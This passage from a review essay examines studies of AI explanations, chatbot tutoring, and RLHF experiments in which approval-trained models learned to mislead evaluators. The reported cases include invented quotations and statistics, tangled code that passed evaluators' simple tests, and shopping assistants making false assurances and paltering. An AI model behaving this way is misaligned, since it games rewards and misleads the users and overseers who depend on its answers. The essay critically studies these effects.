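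A better defense is that universities can learn about more than exam results from ratings. Benton and Ryalls (2016) point out in *Challenging Misconceptions About Student Ratings of Instruction* that students observe a class week after week, and recommend ratings as one source of evidence among many. Graf (2023), in *Making Sense of Today's Use of Student Evaluations of Teaching (SET)*, notes that one can also define effective teaching by how engaged or satisfied students are. By that definition, ratings may be quite accurate, but they still wouldn't show who had learned the most. Kornell and Hausman also want to keep ratings, but not as the only basis for judging teachers.

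Few studies directly examine what happens when universities select teachers by their ratings. Carrell and West rank professors the academy already employed, but do not follow how promotion by ratings changes a department over the years. Teachers may also change how they teach once their careers depend on ratings, and Stroebe (2020) argues in *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation* that they have. Testing the claim properly would require comparing what students can do at similar universities that give ratings different weight.

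### Learning with chatbots

Students now also get explanations from chatbots, which developers can change much faster than a university can change its faculty. The 102-student experiment described earlier kept the chatbot's text fixed. Other experiments let people use a working system and then tested them without it.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) studied nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, students practiced math problems and then took an exam without help. Some practiced with their books and notes, some with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, and some with a tutor version that had the correct solutions and teachers' instructions to give hints instead of answers.

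During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those with only books and notes, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the group with books and notes, while the tutor group scored about the same as that group. Students who had used the plain chatbot didn't think they had done worse, and those who had used the tutor thought they had done better.

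A school that chose the version students felt best about would have kept the tutor, which at least did no harm. But asking students would not have revealed that the plain chatbot was harming them. The plain chatbot also got the problems right only about half the time. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would remove one source of confusion but might make copying the answer more tempting.

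People sometimes notice that they have learned less. *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants in total. Participants looked up a practical topic, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had read a chatbot's summary wrote shorter and less original advice than those who had followed web links, and other people were less willing to take it. This happened even when both groups had seen the same core facts. The summary readers also reported that their knowledge was shallower, which is consistent with the weaker advice they wrote. However, the advice is an indirect test of learning, because people who felt less invested in the task may have written less than they knew.

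In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 percent and the unassisted group 67 percent. The unassisted group also reported learning more. Programmers may be better than high-school students at noticing that an assistant did the work for them, or it may be easier to notice when they end up with code they didn't write.

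Well-designed tutors can also raise tested learning. Google and the education company Eedi (2025) ran a trial with 165 students in British secondary schools, in which human tutors checked every message from an AI model before sending it. Students who got this help solved about 66 percent of the first problems they met on the next topic, compared with 61 percent for students whose human tutors wrote the messages themselves. The trial was too small to establish that the AI model was better, but it suggests that the help did not leave students with weaker skills afterwards.

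Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. They gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson at home with an AI tutor and another in an active class, the format in which students had learned more than in lectures in Deslauriers and colleagues' experiment. The tutor led students through each problem step by step, using solutions the instructors had written in advance. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, usually in less time, and felt more engaged and motivated. They took the test right after the lesson, and the survey did not ask how much they thought they had learned. Kestin and colleagues designed the tutor around research on teaching, not students' ratings, so their experiment doesn't show whether the gain would last if a developer then adjusted the tutor to maximize how much students liked it.

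## User studies of explanations given by AI systems

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers. The reasons may teach people something, as the AI tutors did, but they also affect whether people accept the answer, which may be wrong.

To study the illusion of comprehension, researchers show some people an AI system's answers alone and others the same answers with explanations. They can measure how well people feel they understand by asking how helpful or clear the explanations were. To test people's understanding, they include wrong answers and count how often people accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones.

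Suppose each group judges 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, with these invented results:

| | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 110 of 200 |
| Answers with explanations | 80 | 20 | 70 | 30 | 110 of 200 |

With explanations, people accepted 80 of the right answers instead of 60, but they also accepted 20 more wrong answers, so they made as many mistakes as before. The explanations made them more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A researcher who looked only at the right answers would conclude that the explanations had helped, but a person can get a perfect score on those by accepting every answer without reading it.

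### Five ways to present an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They recruited high-school graduates, who would know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person saw eight problems with answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1, judged whether each answer was right, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

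The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first saw only the AI's answers. The second also saw the model's full reasoning, which is the text it writes before it answers, and the third saw a summary of that reasoning instead. The fourth saw the answers with a short argument by another model that the answer was right. The fifth saw one argument for the answer and one against, both written by that other model. The last four groups also said whether the text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer.

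| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Text rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

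People rated the one-sided arguments helpful more often than any other format, but they also accepted the most wrong answers after reading them. A company that chose a format by its users' helpfulness ratings would therefore have picked the one with the highest false acceptance rate.

The 83 percent is itself a sign of an illusion. The model that wrote the one-sided arguments never saw DeepSeek R1's reasoning. It received the problem and the answer, with instructions to explain why the answer was correct, so it could only guess how R1 had arrived there. Yet people said these arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer far more often than they said so of R1's own reasoning. (A model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful record of how it reaches an answer either.)

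The figures Palod and colleagues report are less clear-cut than their conclusion that the reasoning and the one-sided arguments were persuasive but not informative. "False trust," their term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw no explanation. People who read one-sided arguments accepted about 4 percentage points more of the wrong answers than the answer-only group did, but about 14 points more of the right ones. Their judgments were correct 58.3 percent of the time, against 53.8 percent for the answer-only group. So these arguments seem to have carried some information, unlike the explanations in the invented example. People found the full reasoning least helpful, but it tied with the two-sided arguments for the highest share of correct judgments, at 60.4 percent.

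False trust also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates as before, only 4 percent of the answers they accepted after one-sided arguments would be wrong. But they would still accept 58 percent of the wrong answers they saw.

Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgments, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points. Chance could easily explain both the 4-point rise in false acceptance with one-sided arguments and the 7-point fall with two-sided ones. The 11-point gap between the two kinds of argument is only about 1.6 standard errors, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because each person judged several answers. The gap in helpfulness between one-sided arguments and full reasoning is much harder to explain by chance.

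When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87 percent of answers and judged correctly 56 percent of the time. When they didn't, they accepted 36 percent and judged correctly 67 percent of the time. Reasoning that seemed helpful may have persuaded them, or they may have rated the reasoning more generously when they had already decided that the answer was right.

### Arguments for and against, and other remedies

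People judged more accurately when they found the argument helpful. With two-sided arguments, they were correct 64 percent of the time when they found the text helpful and 51 percent when they didn't. With one-sided arguments, the figures were 60 and 50 percent. The gap was slightly larger for two-sided arguments, but people rated each kind unhelpful fewer than 60 times. Only a larger study could show whether helpfulness ratings track accuracy more closely when an explanation includes a case against the answer.

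An argument against a correct answer can have little substance. In one problem, the AI correctly evaluated an integral. The argument against its answer listed mistakes that someone might make, such as a sign error that would lead to another of the multiple-choice options, but included no actual mistake by the AI. A careful reader could take this as a sign that the answer was sound, but a hurried reader might notice only the doubts.

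The benefit of two-sided arguments may depend on what readers already know. People who thought they could solve a problem given more time judged 64 percent of answers correctly with two-sided arguments and 47 percent with the answer alone. People who said they knew the solution immediately did worse with two-sided arguments, judging 62 percent correctly compared with 80 percent with the answer alone. These subgroups are smaller than the full groups, so the reversal may be due to chance, but reading a list of possible errors could plausibly lead some people to abandon a correct judgment.

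Other remedies make people think before they see the AI's recommendation. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that these reduce overreliance but give people a worse experience, much as active classes did for physics students. A developer who selected designs by user satisfaction would tend to remove them. The paper instead favors having the system predict what a person would probably have chosen and explain how its own choice differs. It reports that these explanations can improve people's own decision-making skills.

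### Narratives that discourage people from overruling the AI

In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) reports on an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators screened real proposals for a social-impact competition run by MIT Solve. Some worked without AI, some saw an AI's recommendation to advance or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. An earlier draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), apparently described the same experiment.

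AI recommendations alone improved the evaluators' decisions, measured against those of an independent expert panel. Adding a rationale made evaluators follow the AI more often but did not improve their decisions. They became especially willing to follow advice to reject, and so turned down more proposals the panel would have advanced. The researchers say the rationales suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person rightly goes against the AI, because evaluators read the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

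Suppose the AI recommends rejecting a proposal for a water sensor. An evaluator who sees only "reject" may open the application to find out why, and discover that it is fairly good. If the AI also says that the team has no plan for maintenance, the evaluator has a reason to stop there, even if the AI is wrong and the plan is on page six of the application. Nguyen's argument about clarity predicts this behavior.

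Wright gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much the rationales mattered. The experiment also treats the panel's opinion as the truth. If a rationale pointed out a real weakness that the panel had missed, an evaluator who acted on it would be counted as wrong.

A similar result has become less certain since it was first published. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes "The Persuasion Paradox", a paper by Ruth Cohen, Lu Feng, Ayala Bloch and Sarit Kraus. In one of their experiments, people who read a fluent explanation caught 16.2 percent of the AI's errors, while people who saw the AI's estimate of its chance of being right caught 37.5 percent. The researchers revised the paper in August 2026. The percentages stayed the same, but the differences between the four kinds of support they tested fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055).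 They also dropped the word "persuasion" and concluded that no single kind of support works best for every task. The result is still some evidence that fluent explanations make errors harder to notice, but not enough to establish that they more than halve the number people catch.

The effect of deliberately misleading explanations is better documented. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 people rate the truth of 20 news headlines or trivia statements. An AI then called each statement true or false, with or without an explanation, and people could revise their ratings. False verdicts misled people more when they came with an explanation. Deceptive explanations also changed beliefs more than honest ones did, though this may be partly because people who already held the right belief had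 less to change after an honest explanation.

People found deceptive explanations less credible when the conclusion didn't follow from the reasons given. Readers therefore seem to check the logic to some extent, which lets them catch invalid arguments but not valid arguments from false premises. They need to know something about the subject to catch a false premise. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of AI-assisted skin-cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to the AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

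### Predicting what a model will do

Some explanations are meant to help people understand the AI system itself. Someone who understands how the system makes decisions should be able to predict its decisions in new cases, so researchers can test these explanations by asking people to make such predictions.

Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to AI explanations. Participants played private lenders and saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. SHAP, a widely used method, explained each estimate by attributing part of its difference from the average risk, 32 percent, to each of the applicant's characteristics. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the estimate by 7 percentage points. The table showed these effects in shades of red and blue.

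Forty people did the study with a moderator present, and 107 did it alone online. They rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7. A 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the characteristics, and a 7 meant also knowing how they interact. They then wrote down how the model worked, predicted its output in eight questions, and saw how many they got right. The table gives their average rating after each step.

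| Rating after | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the estimates without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their score | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The online group answered 2.66 questions correctly on average and the moderated group 2.85, where guessing would give about 1.9. Taking the test did not lower average ratings. Like the people who drew impossible bicycles, participants apparently couldn't tell that they were doing badly until they saw the result. The online group then lowered its ratings by about 0.8 standard deviations, far more than the 0.10 that Meyers and colleagues found among people who only copied out a paragraph between ratings. Repeated rating therefore can't explain most of the drop.

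The explanations raised online participants' ratings by 0.42 points, but the increase did not last once participants saw their test scores. The study doesn't show whether the explanations improved people's predictions, because everyone explored them before taking the test.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made the missing comparison using a language model, testing how well people predicted its answers with and without its explanations. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer, and a changed version of the question. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might become "Do some birds fly?" The volunteers then predicted GPT-4's answer to the changed question. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

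With explanations, correct predictions rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or 14 more out of 700. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance, though Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model. The explanations always came in the second phase, so some of the added confidence may come from practice or a second look.

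The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation can help when it states the rule behind an answer, because people can apply that rule to the next case. One explanation mentioned a national program that offers free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used the eligibility criterion to predict the answer to a related question about who gets lunch at school. But people may mistake an incidental detail for a rule. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, a volunteer inferred that the model would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

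Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Explanations raised the stronger model's accuracy by about 15 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 31, far more than they raised the volunteers' accuracy. A language model's predictions matched people's only about 60 percent of the time, so language models are a poor substitute for human readers in this kind of test.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used only AI readers to test explanations of a model that forecasts a French household's weekly electricity use. Two language models turned SHAP's figures into prose. In an earlier study, narratives produced this way had scored above 4 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and comprehensibility. The same two language models then served as judges in five tasks, including estimating how far off a forecast was and recognizing when the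 forecasting model had received abnormal data.

The narratives did not improve the judges' accuracy on any task. On the first task, judges were right 41.7 percent of the time when they had the SHAP figures and the forecasting model's error statistics, and 39.2 percent when they also had the narrative. The data are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. When the input data were abnormal, the narratives seem to have made judges less likely to flag the forecast as unreliable.

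Lukassen and colleagues also report that narratives inflated confidence, as did text with no useful content. On the first task, however, adding a narrative to the same figures raised average confidence only from 3.81 to 3.92, which was not statistically significant. The narratives scored well for comprehensibility without helping their readers, but these readers already had the numbers and could presumably interpret them. A person who can't make sense of a SHAP table might gain more from the prose, or might be more easily reassured by it.

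### Translations that are easier to read than the original

A translation or summary can become easier to read because it leaves things out. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice these omissions. They told 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, that a system had translated English texts into Chinese and back, so participants could compare the result with the original. The researchers had actually prepared the results in advance. ChatGPT wrote an easy-to-read version of each text, and a researcher then made a more faithful version by restoring what ChatGPT had simplified or left out.

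For two simple stories, people rated the quality of the faithful versions higher on average, at 5.85 out of 7 against 5.27. For two passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the averages were almost the same, 5.23 and 5.21, even though the easy versions had lost much more of the original. On a measure of shared content words, where 1 is an exact match, the faithful versions of Aurelius scored 0.45 and the easy ones 0.14. That measure also penalizes good paraphrases, but the faithful versions scored higher on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning too.

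People could see the original in both cases, but apparently they could use it to judge faithfulness only when the original was simple. Mao and colleagues warn that training on such ratings may favor readable translations that omit or alter content. People didn't prefer the easy versions of Aurelius, so these ratings wouldn't push a model towards them. The results support the slightly weaker worry that the ratings wouldn't stop a model from dropping content for some other reason.

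The researchers collected ratings of the easy and the faithful versions at different times, between 2023 and 2025, so people's expectations of AI may have changed in between. The simple and difficult texts also differed in genre, length and period, and there were only two of each, so it is unclear whether difficulty kept people from noticing the losses.

### Better ratings, and when explanations help

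In November 2026, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel reported in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* that people felt they understood an AI model better when they read AI-written explanations. They showed 128 people seven charts of a kind experts use to explain AI predictions, once alone and once with an explanation written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the written explanations, agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose by 0.26. Felt understanding rose for all seven charts, and most among people who had seldom used such tools. Results were similar in an earlier sample of 63 people, with explanations by an older model.

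Truss and colleagues also asked for helpfulness ratings and written comments, and recorded how long people spent on each page, which did not reliably change. They did not test whether anyone understood the charts or could tell good predictions from bad ones. Some people probably did learn something, since anyone new to heatmaps would learn from being told that yellow marks the areas that most influenced the model. But people who rated the explanations as more helpful did not report larger gains in understanding, and the experiment can't show whether trust rose for the right predictions.

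The explanations may also have raised trust without making the model any clearer. The researchers had told GPT-5.6 Sol to mention relevant accuracy improvements, and its explanation of a circuit board heatmap ended by citing a study in which such heatmaps had helped factory inspectors. That citation could make readers trust the prediction more even if they hadn't understood the heatmap.

The factory result is good evidence that explanations can help. According to that text, heatmaps raised the inspectors' balanced accuracy, which weights good and faulty boards equally, from 88.6 to 96.3 percent. The inspectors caught 93 percent of defects with heatmaps, up from 82 percent, and worked just as fast. Truss and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis which found that explanations improved people's performance on average, and a study in which written explanations from language models improved radiological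 diagnosis.

SmarterArticles suggests that explanations help or hurt depending on whether the reader can check them. This fits the factory study, since an inspector can look at the highlighted part of the board and see whether a component is missing. A high-school graduate who reads a fluent argument about an integral would have to work through the calculus to find the error.

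## Training experiments that reward human approval

In the user studies, people judged existing explanations, and nobody used their judgments to produce new ones. Training experiments add that step by rewarding a language model for outputs that people would approve of. If people approve more often afterwards but the outputs are no more correct, training has only made the model more convincing.

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind, and the earlier estimate of gloss used correlations from their student evaluators. Another group has since reviewed the code and found serious problems.

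### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known right answers. In the reading task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Several people working without a time limit had determined the right answer, and the wrong option was the incorrect answer with the most votes. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that puzzle, about 34 on average.

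Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters each: Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first learned to imitate example solutions. Reinforcement learning then adjusted them to earn more reward, and the researchers tried three rewards:

- For reading, a *task-specific* reward model imitated people's judgments of answers and arguments of this kind. The judgments came from an earlier study that set no time limit.
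- Also for reading, a *general* reward model imitated preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to a prompt and pick the better one.
- For programming, too few human judgments existed to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the correlation between two people's verdicts.

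People then judged outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which outputs were which. For reading, 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct verdicts and had dismissed careless evaluators after a trial round.

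| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

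If correctness stayed exactly the same, the table also shows how approvals changed for right and wrong answers. In programming, approval and errors rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the additional approvals went to wrong programs. With the general reward, about eight of the nine additional approvals per hundred answers went to wrong ones. With the task-specific reward, evaluators approved about eleven more wrong answers per hundred and five fewer right ones. Palod and colleagues' one-sided arguments had a milder effect, since people who read them accepted more of both right and wrong answers.

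Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptance only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per task. They also checked that a few evaluators weren't responsible for the increase. Among evaluators of reading answers, error rates rose for 71 percent with the task-specific reward and 76 percent with the general one. They also rose for nine of the ten programmers, though the result for programming is only just statistically significant (p = .049). Evaluators didn't put in less effort when judging the trained model. They used the full three minutes on reading answers both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

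### How the outputs changed

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but its later inventions were more convincing. When asked what would happen if funds went to open-access journals, the trained model defended the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of statistics, such as a gain of $1.7 billion a year for the British economy. The evaluator agreed and cited the statistics as the reason. Before training, the model might also start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which revealed the mistake. After training, it usually defended one answer throughout and made subtler errors of reasoning.

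Wrong programs changed differently. They had fewer helper functions (which split a program into named parts) and more complicated control flow. In one example, the original program put its main check in a separate function, where evaluators could easily find the error. The trained model's program used tangled, nested loops and conditions. It passed all the tests that evaluators wrote but only 26.8 percent of those in the benchmark, compared with 58.3 percent for the original program. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

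Approval rose even though the programs became harder to read. Evaluators reported how confident they were that an output was correct, but weren't asked how clear it was or how well they understood it, so the experiment measures misplaced approval rather than rated clarity. Evaluators may even have accepted incorrect programs *because* the code was hard to follow. Those who couldn't trace the logic had to rely on simple tests, which the model had learned to pass. The reading arguments are closer to gloss, since a consistent argument with quotations is probably easier to follow, but without clarity ratings this is a guess.

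As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness instead. The models were correct more often after this training, and false acceptance rose much less. In the reading task, this reward did not depend on the argument, and evaluators often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure. These results suggest that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the rise in false acceptance.

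Wen and colleagues tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity to identify misleading outputs. The detector works almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own model's programs.

### A reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally wanted to build on the experiment. While rerunning the reading task, they noticed that each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time. Even before reinforcement learning, the published model chose B in 88.5 percent of cases. They searched the code for the reason and found two problems.

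Both reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, which was usually a story. They could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text.

The other was that the model that answered the questions saw only the beginning of each story. The code cut stories off after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although they averaged about 5,000. Llama 2 can read only about 4,000 tokens at a time, so some shortening was unavoidable, but not this much. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that 86 to 88 percent did not contain enough information to determine the right answer. GPT-4o is a reasonable judge of this, since it answered 92 to 95 percent of the questions correctly with the full story.

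The trained model therefore had to guess most answers, and the reward model couldn't distinguish good guesses from bad ones, so the only reliable way to get more reward was to argue more persuasively.

Chandna and colleagues then retrained a model with the general reward. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward rose. In their earlier rerun of the original setup, the reward also rose, but accuracy fell slightly.

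A further experiment was meant to separate the effect of the missing text from that of the other changes. It kept Llama 3.1 and the new prompts, but again withheld the stories from the reward model and shortened them for the answering model. Accuracy stayed close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, so the improvement required the full stories.

This last run doesn't support Chandna and colleagues' conclusion that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking in the original experiment. They define reward hacking as reward going up while accuracy goes down. The text was missing again in this run, but there was no reward hacking by that definition, so the older model or the prompts must have contributed to the original result. The run does count as reward hacking by the broader definition from earlier, because the reward rose while accuracy stayed near chance, much as Wen and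 colleagues had reported.

The re-examination is also incomplete. Chandna and colleagues retrained a model in only one of the three settings, partly because each run took about three days on eight expensive processors. They didn't repeat the human study in any setting. For the task-specific reward, they argue from the code that the same problems apply. In programming, they found that the code cut short about 30 percent of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit could encourage denser programs that are harder to read. But in a December 2025 version of the article, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in programming.

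### The reply, and what survives

Wen and colleagues replied in the same 2025 version. They say that popular training software commonly cuts off long texts, and that leading AI companies can probably afford to train on long texts but many others can't. They deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source for every answer. Earlier research on weak supervision, in which the judge knows less than the AI system, had done something similar. They regard intention as a matter of degree and accept that others may classify the misleading behavior differently, but they stand by their claim that it was unintended.

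The argument about time-pressed people doesn't fit the experiment well, though it is reasonable in itself. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the evaluators it stood in for. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier research had other aids to make up for the missing text.

Readers of the original paper also had little chance to notice that the reward model wasn't shown the story. A table in the appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the inputs of the answering model, which did see the beginning. Withholding the story matters because Wen and colleagues presented their setup as standard practice, in contrast to experiments that use rewards designed to be hacked. A reward model that can't see the evidence is some way from standard practice, even if nobody meant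 the model to mislead anyone.

Even so, people accepted many more wrong answers after training, although they could check the passage and the reward model could not. A model trained with a reward model that has less information can therefore learn to persuade people who have more. Truncating the stories must also have left some room for improvement, because the control model, which was rewarded for correct answers and presumably saw the same shortened stories, became more accurate.

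The experiment is no longer good evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, or that the effect is this large. Once the model could find the right answer, training on approval made it right more often. This fits the condition on Nguyen's argument, since being right was apparently the easiest way to seem right. The risk should be greatest for questions near the limit of a model's ability, or ones it lacks the information to answer.

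Nobody knows how convincing the retrained model's remaining errors were, because no person judged them. Suppose false acceptance rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent, as in the original experiment, while accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. Out of 100 answers, people would accept about 24 wrong ones before training and 20 afterwards, even though each remaining error would be much harder to catch.

The criticism affects the programming result least, since most problem descriptions fit within the limit. But the study used only ten evaluators for this result, and the reward came from two automatic tests. The result shows that training a model on a weak check can produce output that fools people who use the same kind of check. It is less relevant to training on human ratings.

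### Shopping assistants trained for satisfied customers

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained AI shopping assistants on ratings, then tested them on people who found out afterwards whether they had received good advice. A customer has to choose among three products and needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the assistant has a table of each product's features, so the customer has to ask.

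Another language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customer and provided the training ratings. It talked to the assistant, chose what to buy, and picked the better of two conversations. The researchers trained one assistant on preferences that the simulated customer gave right after the conversation, and another on preferences it gave after learning how the purchase had turned out, which they call hindsight.

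The researchers then recruited 200 people, assigned half to each assistant, and spread them over ten shopping scenarios. People rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after the conversation. Those who had bought something then learned whether it had the feature they needed, rated their satisfaction again, and decided whether to return it. The researchers also scored each choice. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored up to 1, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product.

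| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at satisfaction after the conversation couldn't have told these assistants apart. Yet customers of the assistant trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. The difference in scores is about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large. Liang and colleagues found a significant correlation between initial satisfaction and how well people had chosen for the assistant trained on hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings.

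The hindsight ratings barely reduce immediate satisfaction, so they look like a promising remedy. They work only if the outcome becomes known or a model can simulate it realistically. It is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but finding out whether a student has understood an explanation of energy takes a test, and the effect of a policy proposal may take years to appear.

The people in this study weren't spending their own money. None of them used the assistant as it was before training, so the evidence that training made matters worse comes from simulated customers, whose satisfaction rose during training while the value of their choices fell. Customers also couldn't check what the assistant told them. They may have understood its claims and made the mistake of believing them, which is more like accurately following a false explanation than overlooking a gap in an argument.

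### Four kinds of misleading language

The same researchers examined what these assistants had learned to write in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech indifferent to truth. The researchers varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. When the product lacked the feature the customer wanted, an assistant based on Llama 3 claimed the product had it 11.8 percent of the time before training and 67.9 percent afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, false assurances rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent.

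The assistant didn't seem to have become confused about the products. The researchers also asked it multiple-choice questions about whether each product had the feature, and used the probabilities it gave to the answers as a measure of its beliefs. Those beliefs changed much less than its claims to customers, although these probabilities are only a rough guide to what a model represents internally.

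They then had another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, look for four kinds of misleading language in three sets of conversations. One set came from the shopping task. Another, written for the study, covered 100 kinds of AI assistant, such as financial advisers and car salespeople. The third consisted of political questions. The table gives the increases in misleading language after training, apparently in percentage points.

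| Kind of language | Shopping | Other assistants | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric: fluent phrases without substance | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Weasel words: vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| Paltering: true statements that mislead by omission | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims: confident assertions without evidence | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |

More than 80 percent of the trained assistant's shopping replies got the highest satisfaction rating, which the paper reports as a 48 percent increase. One of these replies went to a customer who wanted the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before training, the assistant correctly recommended a $302 model. After training, it recommended a $268 model that "may meet your requirement" and called it popular and great value, without mentioning that it had no information about that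 model's filter.

Of the four kinds of language, empty rhetoric is the closest to gloss, and it didn't seem to hurt customers in this setting. The researchers estimated how each kind affected the score of the customer's choice when the other three stayed the same. Empty rhetoric had no clear effect before or after training. Paltering lowered the score by 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards, and unverified claims lowered it by more than half a point both times.

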